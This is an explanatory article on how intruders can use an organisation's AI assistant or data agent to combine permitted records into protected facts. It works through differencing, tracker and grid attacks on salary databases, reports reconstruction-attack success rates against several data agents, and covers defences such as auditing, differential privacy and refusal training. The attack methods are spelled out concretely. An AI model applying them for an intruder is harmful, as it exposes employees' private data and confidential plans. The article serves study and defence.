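# How an intruder can use an organisation's own AI assistant to piece together protected information

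## What the risk is and where the idea comes from

An organisation's AI assistant is a language model that is connected to its mail, files, calendars and databases and answers staff questions in ordinary language. It is usually designed to read only what the person asking has permission to read. These permissions protect a single document well enough, but they are much less effective at protecting a fact that a reader could work out from several documents even though none of them states it. Compositional leakage occurs when several answers together disclose a protected fact that no single answer discloses. An intruder who has taken over an employee's account can cause it on purpose.

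Suppose an intruder has the password of someone in a company's facilities team and wants to know whether the company is about to buy a competitor. The board has told only eleven people, and no file open to facilities staff mentions a purchase. But the team's calendar shows a meeting room reserved under a code word for three Thursdays in a row, and an email requests visitor passes for four people from a law firm that handles mergers. A travel file shows two trips by the finance director to the town where the competitor has its head office. Someone has also requested a quote for 140 desks by spring. Facilities staff need all four records to do their jobs. When the intruder asks the assistant what the company is planning, it finds all of them and replies that an acquisition looks likely, naming the probable target.

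*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this risk in which nobody intends harm. A user asks a personal assistant to process a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch companion recruits for a competitor, and an old search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It then sends the user's manager a report suggesting that the user may be looking for another job. The leak here is a by-product of a helpful answer, whereas an intruder asks for the conclusion directly.

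### How an assistant arrives at an answer

An employee, or someone logged in as one, types a question. The assistant turns it into keywords for the mail system, a structured query for a database, and often a lookup in an index of embeddings. Embeddings are lists of numbers that place passages of similar meaning close together, so the search can find a passage that shares no words with the question. The assistant searches under the account's permissions and retrieves the items that account may see. The model then reads those items together and writes an answer. A data agent, meaning an assistant that plans and runs its own queries and calculations, repeats this process many times, using what it finds in each round to decide what to look for next.

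*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in data agents, points out that filtering the final answer, as an operator could with a plain chatbot, no longer covers all the places where sensitive data appears. A data agent also handles sensitive material in the queries it writes, the rows it gets back and the notes it keeps between steps, and the user sees little of this. The permission check tests each item separately when it is retrieved, and nothing later in the basic sequence tests whether several permitted items together reveal a forbidden one.

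Lahjouji and Colaco also observe that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires. If an assistant can open files that the account cannot, the intruder can read them directly instead of inferring what they contain, and the remedy is better permission design. Compositional leakage would remain even if every permission were set correctly.

### What the intruder has, and what the assistant adds

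In this threat model, an intruder already controls a legitimate account or session, either as an outsider with stolen credentials or as a dishonest employee. The intruder has only that account's permissions. Nobody has altered the model, the index or the documents, and the assistant works as intended. The intruder asks the assistant questions, reads the answers and asks more questions.

Database researchers working for the US military settled on much the same adversary decades ago. In *NCSC Technical Report* 005, a mid-1990s review for the government's National Computer Security Center, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues rank insiders as the primary threat and malicious code as the second. By an insider they mean an authorised user who may see some of the information in a system but not all of it. An outsider can become one by stealing a password. They also explain that the problem is awkward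 for security staff because the information leaks through the meaning of the data, without anyone penetrating a security mechanism.

Compositional leakage differs from memorisation, in which a model repeats personal details from its training data. Memorised text is stored in the model itself, so mailbox permissions have no effect on it. Compositional leakage draws on live records that the model may never have processed before the question arrived. Researchers have studied memorisation far more. According to Northeastern University's *The five crucial ways LLMs can endanger your privacy*, computer scientist Tianshi Li reviewed over 1,300 conference papers on privacy and language models and found that 92% concentrated on memorisation and leakage. Li considers aggregation and inference badly understudied by comparison.

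Prompt injection is also different. An outsider with no account hides instructions in an email or web page, and somebody else's assistant reads and follows them, working against its user. In the facilities case, the attacker is the user and the assistant does what they ask, so a filter for planted instructions would find nothing.

The intruder could have opened the calendar and the travel file by hand. To judge how much harm the assistant adds, the fair comparison is therefore with the same intruder, holding the same account for the same length of time, who has only an ordinary search box and must read the files personally. Given unlimited time and enough background knowledge, that person would learn everything the assistant could have pointed out. Intruders rarely have either. They may lose the account within days, and they often don't know the organisation well enough to guess that an order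 for desks matters. Li notes that these systems retrieve, analyse and synthesise information much faster than people can, but this is a difference of degree, and its size will vary from case to case. An experiment can't measure that difference if it counts how often an assistant reveals a secret but never gives the same task to a person with a search box.

### Aggregation and inference

People often use "aggregation" and "inference" interchangeably. In the definition Ashby and colleagues use, aggregation concerns a collection that needs a higher classification than any item in it. Inference is deducing higher-level information from lower-level data that a user can already see. In the facilities case, gathering the four records is aggregation, and concluding from them that the company is buying its competitor is inference.

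The traditional example of aggregation is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified as a whole even though each entry is unclassified. Ashby and colleagues ask what exactly the agency wants to hide with such a rule. It could be the number of staff, the size of one department, or the presence of people with special skills. Somebody could infer each of these facts from the book, so a rule about a collection is usually a rule about an inference that nobody has spelled out. They insist on spelling out the inference first. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, similarly argued that a database's owners should be able to state the specific secrets they want to protect against overdisclosure.

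Some cases are manageable. An employee's name and a salary figure may each be harmless while the pairing is sensitive, and a database designer can label the pairing and restrict it. Protection is much harder when sensitivity depends on the number of records. Engineers need to know about individual circuit outages on a network, and an adversary learns little from one or two. A list of all the current outages, however, can show that the network temporarily depends on a single link. Treating every circuit record as secret would be impractical, and nobody can say how many records together become sensitive.

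The US Army's list of its own units raises a further difficulty. Facts about each unit are unclassified, but the Army classifies the list as a whole, presumably to hide its fighting capability. Even if the Army hid the combat units, a reader could count the communications units and estimate its fighting capability from those. Ashby and colleagues concluded that finding effective mechanisms for this sort of rule was still a research problem, and noted that some researchers thought the rules themselves unsound.

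An older paper, *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979), states the whole problem formally. A user knows one set of data elements, K, and must not learn another, U. Every query can enlarge K, and security fails once K and U share any element. With numerical data, the simplest way to enlarge K is differencing, which means subtracting one permitted total from another to find a single record's value. With mail and calendars, the inferences are looser, and most fall short of proof. The four facilities records, for example, only make an acquisition probable, but that may be enough for someone planning to trade on the news.

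Dobkin, Jones and Lipton allowed that K might include information that was never in the database. Many later researchers instead adopted what Ashby and colleagues call a closed-world assumption, under which both the evidence and the secret must be in the database. This assumption made the mathematics manageable, but Ashby and colleagues warned that a real adversary would also use knowledge of the field, common knowledge and common sense. A language model brings a good deal of all three to every question, so the intruder in the facilities account does not have to know which law firms handle mergers.

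### Classifying the compilation

Under US classification policy, a collection of items can be secret even if each item is harmless. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that the individual items do not reveal and that meets the normal standards for secrecy. Those standards include an official's judgement that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

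Arvin Quist, a classification specialist, had already argued that officials should mostly avoid classifying compilations of unclassified information. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, which first appeared as an article in 1992, Quist reasons that an adversary who can get the items can also compile them, so classifying the compilation costs money and protects nothing. Quist also argues that if releasing each item does zero damage, the total damage is still zero. The argument relies on a Department of Energy "keystone principle", under which nobody may divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified, so at least one part must stay classified. If a compilation does reveal a secret, then somebody has probably misclassified one of the items, and the remedy is to protect that item.

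Quist also relays a puzzle about the alternative. If the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified, is a list of 23 locations classified, and is a list of 499?

The courts have been less strict. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a reporter asked for readiness ratings covering all 168 of the Army's major combat units. At the time, an Army regulation declared a single unit's ratings unclassified. The trial court ordered the release, saying that different people could get round any rule about compilations by requesting one unit each. The Army replied that it would have spotted such an attempt very early. An appeals court sided with the Army, largely because it deferred to the Army's reading of its own rules. By then the Army had changed the regulation to make each single-unit rating Confidential, which is the fix that follows from Quist's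 approach.

Quist makes one large exception, for compilations that take expertise. When an expert selects the reliable or pertinent items from a mass of material and comments on them, the result contains information that the items did not, and officials may have grounds to classify it. A township map drawn from public land records takes only clerical work and adds no knowledge. An AI assistant blurs this distinction because it lets a person with no expertise get some of an analyst's work done on demand, such as picking four revealing records out of thousands and explaining what they suggest. The keystone remedy may also fail here, because it depends on the owner finding and protecting a piece of information that every route to the secret requires, and the Army's unit list suggests that often no such piece exists.

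### Practical obscurity

The U.S. Supreme Court reached nearly the opposite conclusion to the one Quist's arithmetic supports in a 1989 personal privacy case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group had used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public demand federal records, to request the FBI's "rap sheet" on a man named Charles Medico. Rap sheets summarise a person's arrests, charges and convictions, and the FBI held them on more than 24 million people. The requesters asked only for what was already a matter of public record. Arrests and convictions are public events that courts usually document, so the Court had to decide whether a summary of them could be private.

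The Court's answer was roughly that the records took work to find. The government spoke of their "practical obscurity", and the justices agreed that papers scattered across courthouses, county archives and police stations differ vastly from "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". They noted that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries even though the individual events were public. In the Court's view, a compilation can affect privacy more than all its parts do together. The Court held that the Act's privacy exemption covered the rap sheet.

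Quist and the Court disagree about whether the effort of compiling information matters. Quist considered an exception for compilations that take substantial work to assemble but rejected it, partly because clerical labour adds no substance. In the Court's view, that labour had kept the facts private. An organisation installing an assistant has more to learn from the Court, because it is about to lose the protection that this labour provided. The ruling itself concerned public access to federal files and places no legal duty on an employer's internal search.

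The facilities records were safe mainly because nobody was going to spend a week reading them. Because permission tables don't list that protection, nobody notices when it is lost.

### The mosaic theory and its critics

Intelligence agencies call this idea the "mosaic theory". A federal appeals court wrote in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978) that gathering foreign intelligence in the computer age is more like building a mosaic than cloak-and-dagger work. David Pozen published the first detailed study of the theory in the Yale Law Journal in 2005. The study's abstract, which appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, describes it as a basic precept of intelligence gathering that items of little or no use individually can take on added significance when combined. Government lawyers cite the theory when they refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

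Pozen accepts that the effect is real but objects to how agencies use it. An agency tells a judge that unknown adversaries might combine a record with other unknown records in some unpredictable way. Pozen told WNYC, the New York radio station, in 2005 that such a claim is "pretty much impossible to rebut". The claim also has no natural limit, because almost any fact could matter next to some other fact, so it tempts agencies whose case for secrecy is otherwise weak. Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government used the theory to close a whole category of deportation hearings without looking at the risks in each one. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, makes the same distinction, calling the theory uncontroversial as a fact about the world but noting that people usually offer it as an argument.

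The standard reply is that the agencies are the experts, since they produce and analyse intelligence for a living and can see pieces of the mosaic that a judge cannot. Pozen argued that courts should defer to the agencies but still review their claims. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, the only Freedom of Information case Pozen knew of in which a mosaic claim had lost, a reporter wanted summary statistics on search warrants that the FBI could use without immediately telling the target. The government said that adversaries would study the pattern and adapt. The court did its own analysis, found the argument too weak and ordered the release.

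Expert warnings would carry more weight if the experts had published a test. The FBI apparently ran one. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), FBI director William Webster described a test named "Operation Mosaic" in a 1982 article on how requesters could combine released records to expose sensitive sources or investigations. *Operation Mosaic* (Gradecki, 2016), a public request for the files, states that the test used previously released documents and showed that the danger was real, and that the FBI had never made any details or results public. The FBI replied that it had no documents matching the request. In *Shapiro*, the court sent a similar dispute back for further proceedings because the FBI had not adequately explained why certain files fell outside the request or how it knew that others no longer existed. Without the method or results,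 outsiders cannot tell how hard it was to combine the records or how often it worked.

An organisation is better placed than those judges to test the risk from its own assistant. It holds the internal pieces of information, and it can question the assistant from an ordinary account and read the answers. For comparison, it can give the same account and questions to a person using a search box. If a manager wants to lock a shared folder because its contents could be combined to reveal protected information, colleagues who need the folder can reasonably ask to see the leak first. Demonstrating the leak settles the argument, but a failed attempt is less conclusive because an intruder may think of a better question or have outside knowledge that the testers lacked.

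## How totals and counts reveal single records, and what limits them

An intruder can use simple arithmetic to work out an exact private figure from two permitted numerical answers, whereas mail and calendars usually lead to only a probable conclusion.

Suppose a company's payroll database gives managers totals and averages but no individual salaries, and blocks queries about groups of fewer than five people. An intruder in a manager's account requests the annual payroll of a 12-person unit and gets $1,140,000. The intruder then requests the payroll of the 11 members who joined before this year and gets $1,046,000. The database allows both queries because both groups are well above the minimum. The $94,000 difference is the newcomer's salary.

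This is the simplest form of differencing. Reporting only averages would give little extra protection. The 12 people average $95,000 and the 11 average $95,091, so multiplying each average by its headcount and subtracting gives $93,999. The intruder could also get the same two totals by asking about the whole unit in December and again after the newcomer arrived in January, if nobody else's pay had changed.

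A fixed payroll report might never single out that group of 11. An assistant probably will, because it is a flexible query interface, meaning it accepts questions its designers did not list in advance. The intruder describes a group in ordinary language and the assistant writes the database query. Statisticians and database researchers were already working on this problem in the 1970s. They tried a series of disclosure controls, which are rules or mechanisms that limit what people can learn from a system's answers, but most of the early ones failed.

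### Minimum group sizes and the tracker

In *The Tracker*, Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) showed how little a minimum group size protects. Their example is a database of 12 employees at an invented college, which refuses questions about groups of fewer than two people. An intruder knows that Dodd is the only female professor of computer science and wants her salary. Asking about female computer science professors fails because the group has one member. But the intruder can ask for the total of all salaries, which is $194,000, and the total for everybody except female computer science professors, which is $179,000. The difference is Dodd's salary, $15,000. To block this, the system has to refuse very large groups too. If the minimum is k and the database holds n people, it answers only when a group has between k and n − k members.

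A tracker gets round both limits. It is a group that the intruder adds to a forbidden question so that it covers enough people to be answered, and then subtracts from the result. The simplest kind, which Jan Schlörer had described earlier, splits what the intruder knows about the target into two parts, here "female" and "computer science professor". The college's women earn $90,000 in total, and the women who are not computer science professors earn $75,000, so Dodd earns $15,000. In the payroll example, the two parts are membership of the unit and the joining date.

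That method needs a new split for every target. Denning and colleagues found a general tracker, a single group that works against everyone in the database. Any group T will do if it has between 2k and n − 2k members. Write q(X) for the total over a group X. The intruder asks for q(T) and q(not T) and adds them to get Q, the total for the whole database. Then, for any group C that is too small to ask about:

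q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − Q

Everyone belongs either to T or to its complement, so the two padded groups together count every person once and the members of C a second time. Subtracting Q therefore leaves only the figure for C. Each padded group has at least 2k members and fewer than n − k, so both stay within the limits. In the college, the seven men can serve as T. The men and Dodd together earn $119,000, and the women, who already include Dodd, earn $90,000. Adding these and subtracting everyone's total of $194,000 gives Dodd's salary, $15,000.

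In a company of 400 people with a minimum group size of five, any group of 10 to 390 people, such as the women or everyone in one office, is a general tracker. Once the intruder has Q, finding each further salary takes two questions.

Raising the minimum, k, does not make the rule secure. A general tracker can exist until k exceeds a quarter of the database, which in this company would mean refusing every question about fewer than 100 people or more than 300. Above that, a pair of groups called a double tracker can do the same job until k exceeds a third of the database. Denning and colleagues concluded that limits this severe destroy a database's usefulness for statistics without securing it.

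Trackers are also easy to find. If the database is at least four times as large as k and its records fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes, a general tracker must exist. For the company of 400, eleven job titles would be enough. Schlörer calculated that when the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups are trackers, so an intruder can find one by guessing.

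The attack works only if the intruder can describe the target uniquely. If the intruder knows only that Dodd is a woman in computer science, two people match and the tracker gives their combined salary. In practice, this requirement offers little protection. Schlörer examined 100 randomly chosen records from a medical database and found that ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of them. An intruder inside a company can often find that many in the staff directory.

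### Suppression and limits on overlap

Statistical offices often protect a published table by suppression, leaving out any cell that describes too few people. If the payroll table lists newcomers and longer-serving staff separately, the publisher blanks the newcomers' cell. But if the table still shows the unit's total and the figure for longer-serving staff, any reader can work out the missing figure by subtraction. The publisher therefore has to remove a second cell that was harmless in itself, and sometimes a third to protect the second.

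With a fixed table this is tedious but possible, because the publisher can see every total before releasing any of them. An assistant creates a new table with each question, and the figure that would complete the subtraction may be one it gave in an answer to somebody else last week.

Another approach is to refuse any question whose group overlaps too much with an earlier group. This would stop the payroll attack, since its two groups share 11 people, but an intruder can still work out one person's salary by combining more totals. Suppose the database requires at least five people in a group and allows any two groups to share at most one person. The intruder arranges 20 of the target's colleagues in a grid of five rows and four columns. The intruder then asks for five salary totals, each covering the target and the four people in one row, and four more, each covering the five people in one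 column. All nine groups satisfy both rules. The row totals together include the target's salary five times and each colleague's once, while the column totals together include each colleague's salary once. Subtracting the sum of the column totals from the sum of the row totals and dividing by five gives the target's salary.

Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, whose *Secure Databases* set out the general problem, had proved that such limits set a minimum number of queries an attacker needs. A minimum of nine might deter somebody working by hand, but a data agent can run nine queries in seconds. The rule also seriously hampers legitimate work. Once the database has reported the payroll for the whole company, it can no longer report it for any department, because everyone in the department was included in the company total.

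Denning and colleagues mention one restriction that does hold. The database can divide its records permanently into blocks and answer questions only about whole blocks. People can then combine questions to isolate a block, but never a person inside it. However, a manager can't ask about a group that cuts across the blocks, and such questions are much of the reason for having a flexible interface.

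### Auditing, and refusals that leak

An auditor here is a program that records every answered question and checks each new one against that record. For sums, it treats each answered question as an equation with the salaries as unknowns, and refuses a new question if adding its equation would determine any one salary. This catches the payroll pair, the tracker and the grid, and allows a lot of harmless overlap between questions that a simple limit on overlap would forbid.

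Auditing works only if the record of questions is complete. An intruder with two accounts can ask for one total from each, so the auditor has to pool everybody's questions, and one employee's questions then limit what others can ask. Once anyone has seen the total for the unit of 12, nobody can see the total for 11 of its members. The auditor also doesn't account for what the intruder learned elsewhere, such as a salary quoted in a job advertisement. An auditor that blocks only exact disclosure will still let an intruder narrow a salary down to within $500.

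More subtly, a refusal can itself give the secret away. Suppose a database holds three values and has already disclosed that their sum is 15. Somebody then asks for the largest value. If it is 8, the auditor can safely answer, because the other two could be 3 and 4 or many other pairs, and nobody knows which record holds the 8. The same is true of every possible maximum except 5. If the largest value is 5, all three must be 5, so answering would disclose everything. The auditor therefore refuses only in that case, and anyone who knows how it works can infer from a refusal that all three values are 5.

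Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). The auditor decides whether to refuse using only the earlier questions, their answers and the new question, without looking at the new question's true answer. The questioner already has the same information and could work out the decision alone, so a refusal reveals nothing new. In the example, the auditor would always refuse to give the maximum after giving the sum, because some set of values that adds up to 15 would be exposed. The drawback is that most of these refusals are unnecessary, since the values are usually not all equal.

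Assistants make this problem worse if they explain their refusals. An assistant that says it can't give a figure "because only one person matches" has revealed how many people match. A fixed refusal message leaves out that detail, but the refusal itself can still reveal information if the decision to send it depended on the hidden data.

### Why small errors are not enough

All these controls keep the answers exact and try to choose which ones to give. Denning and colleagues argued that a system cannot provide both complete secrecy and exact statistics for any group a user names. The natural choice is to give up exactness. If each payroll total were off by a random amount, subtracting one from another would give the wrong salary.

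In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied how large the error has to be to protect individual records. In their model, each of n people has a single private bit, such as whether they have ever received a disciplinary warning. A user can name any subset of people and ask how many have a 1, and the database answers with some error. Dinur and Nissim proved that if the errors stay well below the square root of n, a user who asks enough questions can use an efficient algorithm to rebuild nearly the whole database. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of people.

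The attacker asks about random subsets and then looks for any candidate database that agrees with all the answers to within the known error. The true database always passes this test, while a badly wrong candidate fails if the attacker asks enough questions. Suppose the database covers 10,000 people and a candidate is wrong about 1,000 of them. A random subset contains about 500 of those mistakes, some too high and some too low. They largely cancel, but the candidate's count for the subset is still typically off by about 16. If the database's answers are never off by more than 3, most random questions will rule out the candidate. After enough questions, any candidate that still fits all the answers is close to the truth.

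The square root of 10,000 is 100. The theorem describes how the necessary error grows and doesn't give an exact cut-off for a database of a given size, but it shows that rounding counts to the nearest five won't stop someone who can ask thousands of questions. Dinur and Nissim also proved that the bound is roughly tight, and that smaller errors can suffice against an attacker with limited time. The intruder must be able to select arbitrary subsets, which an assistant that can filter on the digits of a staff number would allow but a menu of standard reports wouldn't.

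### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, ties the amount of error to the number and type of questions. It means adding calibrated random noise so that the answers barely depend on any one person's record. Formally, a randomised mechanism M is ε-differentially private (the Greek letter is epsilon) if, for every pair of databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible outputs:

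Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so no output can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's record as without it. With ε = 0.01, the two probabilities differ by at most about 1%. This guarantee, which none of the earlier controls offered, holds whatever the person looking at the output already knows and however they process it.

For a count, the usual mechanism adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale, b, is also the average size of the error. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, and shifting the distribution by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b). For a single count, a scale of 1/ε therefore gives the promised bound of e^ε. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) added noise to the results of correct queries in *SAFENLIDB*,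 a study of assistants that query databases. The answers were off by an average of 1.04 at ε = 1 and 10.08 at ε = 0.1, close to the 1 and 10 that the formula predicts.

Privacy losses from separate answers add up, so the total allowed is called a privacy budget. If 100 counts share a total of ε = 1 equally, each gets 0.01 and needs noise of scale 100. More refined accounting, which accepts a tiny probability that the guarantee fails, lets the noise grow roughly with the square root of the number of questions. This reduces the noise modestly for 100 questions and greatly for 10,000.

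Noise of scale 100 has little effect on a count of 40,000 patients but makes a count of 12 employees meaningless. Sums are harder to protect, because one person can change a payroll total by their entire salary. If the company caps salaries at $200,000 in the calculation and splits ε = 1 evenly between the intruder's two questions, each total needs noise of scale $400,000. That hides the newcomer's $94,000, but the unit's payroll total would typically be off by about a third. For a company with 4,000 employees and a payroll of $380 million, the same noise is about 0.1 per cent of the total.

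Somebody also has to decide whether accounts share one budget or each have their own. If each has its own, an intruder with two accounts can use twice as much on the same data. If all accounts share one, a busy week of legitimate questions can leave nothing for the rest of the year, and waiting doesn't restore it. Lahjouji and Colaco distinguish the common practice of fixing a budget in advance from a "utility-first" approach, in which the analyst states how accurate an answer must be and the mechanism uses as little of the privacy budget as it can to achieve that. This makes sense for important decisions, but an intruder using the assistant would also choose the required accuracy, so the total still needs a limit.

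Some employees also need exact figures. Whoever runs the payroll needs them to pay people the right amount, and an intruder who takes over that account sees exact salaries without having to subtract one total from another.

Differential privacy protects the individuals behind a statistic, but most secrets in a company's mail don't involve statistics. Suppose one memo names the company that the board plans to buy. Differential privacy would require the assistant's replies to be almost the same whether or not the memo exists, so even an authorised reader couldn't learn from them what the memo says. An average over 4,000 salaries can be both useful and private because it depends very little on any one salary.

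If 40 documents hint at the same acquisition, differential privacy's guarantee for each document gives the group little protection. The bound weakens from e^ε for one record to e^(40ε) for 40, which at ε = 1 is too weak to be useful. Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about a whole population. A noisy travel report could still show that the finance department's trips to one town had risen from 10 to 300, because that pattern doesn't depend on any one traveller. An organisation therefore needs other controls to guard against an assistant joining scattered text into a conclusion.

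### Reconstruction attacks on data agents

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested whether these old attacks work on current data agents. They studied four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery conversational agent. One of their examples applies the payroll subtraction to taxes. An attacker asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total without the North, which has only one taxpayer.

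The study covers 14 attack techniques, most of which don't involve compositional leakage. Some plant false data for other users to find, and some trick an agent into wasting computing time. For each technique, a language model generated 25 test attacks, or payloads, by applying five templates to five business databases, for a total of 350. BigQuery's agent could run 275 of them because it supports only SQL, the standard database query language. The researchers also reran the full set on DB-GPT with three other language models, bringing the total to 3,075 tests.

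In two of the techniques, the attacker tries to rebuild protected records from queries that the rules allow. In one, the attacker chooses each query and combines the answers. In the other, the attacker gives the agent a single broad goal, and the agent plans the queries and combines the answers. The success rates were as follows.

| System | Attacker chooses the queries | Agent plans from one goal |
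|---|---|---|
| Databricks Genie Code | 0% | 4% |
| BigQuery conversational agent | 12% | 12% |
| Four open-source agents, lowest to highest | 8% to 44% | 20% to 40% |
| DB-GPT with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44% | 40% |
| DB-GPT with Gemini-3-flash | 32% | 4% |
| DB-GPT with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 8% |
| DB-GPT with Sonnet-4.6 | 16% | 8% |

Each rate is based on 25 payloads, so the 4% for Databricks is one success. It was the only success against Databricks across the six techniques that aimed at unauthorised actions or disclosures. In many of the blocked cases, the Databricks agent cited a security or product policy it had to follow.

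Wang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that multi-step reasoning makes leakage easier. With DeepSeek-V3.2, an agent that planned its own queries from one goal did about as well as an attacker who chose the queries. With the other three models, the attacker's queries succeeded 19 times out of 75 and the agent's plans only 5 times out of 75. This may be because a single broad goal makes the user's aim clear, which gives the model something to refuse, while a series of modest questions about totals does not. The study didn't test this explanation.

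An intruder who can't do the arithmetic needs the agent to plan the attack, so even a low success rate matters. Someone who understands differencing is better off asking for the totals separately. The agent makes that attack more convenient, but the person could have carried it out with any query tool that accepts arbitrary groups. The study doesn't compare the agent with a person using such a tool.

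The success rates don't show how often an agent rebuilt a full record, because the study counted an attack of this type as successful if it had any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single response. Wang and colleagues also link both techniques to a second weakness, which is that agents share database accounts that can read more than the user is allowed to. Some of the successes may therefore owe as much to loose permissions as to inference. A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is secure either. DataInterpreter looked relatively safe across the whole study mainly because it often failed to connect to the database.

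The results show that the choice of language model changes the risk but does not remove it. The same agent framework, with the same payloads, leaked in 44% of attacker-led attempts with one model and 16% with another. All four models now have successors, which may be better at noticing an attack and are probably also better at planning one. Wang and colleagues attribute the attacker-led successes to missing controls on what the system outputs, such as minimum group sizes, limits on the number of queries and differential privacy. Minimum group sizes would have forced the attacker to use a tracker, but would not have stopped that method from working.

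### Training a model to refuse

Liu and colleagues trained the language model itself to recognise a dangerous sequence of questions. Their system, SAFENLIDB, receives a description of the database, a list of privacy rules in ordinary language, the earlier questions with their queries, and the new question. It first reasons about whether answering would break a rule, given the earlier questions and queries. If it judges the new question safe, it writes the database query; otherwise it refuses.

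A typical rule forbids revealing the names of students with learning disabilities. A user could get round it by asking for a list of all students and then a list of those without learning disabilities. Neither list breaks the rule on its own, but the students missing from the second list are the ones with learning disabilities. Liu and colleagues call this a complement query, which is a form of differencing that uses names instead of numbers.

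Real examples of such attacks are scarce, so a larger language model invented them. Starting from 2,000 synthetic databases, it wrote privacy rules and then sequences of one to three questions that broke those rules in nine ways. It also wrote safe sequences, some by replacing a crucial question in an unsafe sequence so that the attack no longer worked. These near misses are important because a model that saw only obvious cases could learn to refuse anything that mentioned a sensitive column. The set had 28,883 examples, each with written reasoning about the privacy risk and the query.

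The researchers trained two small open models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on this material. Each model then made eight attempts at every example, and a program checked whether the safety verdict was right and whether the query returned the correct result. Further training taught the model to prefer attempts that got both right. When an attempt got only one wrong, the program replaced the correct half with the matching text from a good attempt, so that the model learned from the mistake and not from an irrelevant difference in wording.

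On a test set called ShieldSQL, the trained Llama model correctly classified 84.6% of sequences as safe or unsafe. The same model scored 52.4% without the training, little better than chance, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 79.1%. The trained model caught 96% of complement queries, up from 52%, and 80% of attacks that inferred a value from aggregates such as totals, up from 53.3%. It did worst when the attacker scattered irrelevant questions through the conversation, catching 63.9%.

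These figures probably overstate how well the system works, because Liu and colleagues built ShieldSQL with the same process that produced the training data, followed by manual checks. On SecureSQL, a test set made by other researchers, accuracy was 64.4%, up from 54.9%. The trained model caught more of the attacks that needed reasoning (69.5%, up from 56.9%) but far fewer of the plain requests for forbidden data (45%, down from 74.1%). Most of the overall gain came from refusing fewer safe questions. SecureSQL is also a weak test of whether a system can stop someone combining answers across questions, since its conversations average only 1.15 questions.

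Training's effect on usefulness depends on how often the model refused questions beforehand. Liu and colleagues found that the share of harmless SecureSQL questions that got a correct result rose from 29.4% to 51% for Llama, because the untrained model had refused so many. For Qwen, the share fell from 57.2% to 48.4%. The untrained Qwen had answered nearly everything and caught only 15% of direct attacks, so this drop came with a large improvement in protection. Even after training, roughly half of the harmless questions on SecureSQL and about two thirds on ShieldSQL got no correct answer. The trained Llama model also wrongly refused about 16% of safe sequences on ShieldSQL.

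Liu and colleagues compare this favourably with differential privacy, which scored zero on the same measure. It scored zero because the measure counts any inexact answer as wrong, even 40,001 patients when there are 40,000. An error that small might matter in payroll but not in hospital planning.

SAFENLIDB decides whether to refuse a new query before running it and without using the values stored in the database, so a refusal can't leak those values as the refused maximum did. A refusal can still reveal the system's rules. For example, some rules protect a named student, and refusing to discuss that student confirms that there is something to protect.

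The more basic problem is that a trained model will sometimes fail, whereas differential privacy offers a guarantee. An intruder who is refused can rephrase the question and try again, and needs only one version to work. The training examples also contain at most three questions, while the grid attack takes nine. Liu and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested got worse as conversations grew longer. Their own system held up much better, but they tested it on conversations averaging about two questions.

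## How a reasoning system joins scattered records into a conclusion

An intruder can recover a salary from two totals by subtraction, but no formula leads from a room booking, a visitor list, a travel file and a quote for desks to the conclusion that a company is buying its competitor. An intruder with only a search box would have to do an analyst's work, breaking the question into smaller ones, finding the records, working out which of them concern the same people or project, inferring what none of them contains, and deciding which findings matter. An assistant can now do part of each job, though the amount of work it saves the intruder and the quality of the evidence vary from job to job.

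### Turning a vague aim into searches

If the intruder in the facilities account types "secret plans" into a search box, nothing useful comes back, because the people who know about the purchase use a code word. An experienced analyst would know what traces an acquisition leaves and search for each in turn. A language model helps the intruder mainly by supplying this expertise. Its training text includes a great deal about how companies buy each other, so it can come up with similar searches from a plain question.

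In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that pieces together information about individuals from public web pages. It starts with a person's name and employer. In each round, a language model reviews what the agent has found and what is still missing, then writes the next searches. If the agent finds that the person studied computer science, for example, it may look for them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

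Human experts and the agent both collected facts about 30 scholars who had agreed to take part. Most research in this area lacks such a comparison with humans. The experts took about 18 minutes per person and found 15.4 facts on average, all of them correct. Running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the agent took about 5 minutes and found 70 facts, 92% of them correct, at a cost of under $3 per person.

The experts drew on more web pages than the agent did, 14.6 against 11.9, but the agent had the advantage because it took far more from each page. Some of this gap may not mean much, since a person can notice a minor fact without writing it down. The agent was not always faster than the experts. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found 96 facts but took 21 minutes. Chen and colleagues chose scholars as a worst case because scholars have unusually full and orderly public records.

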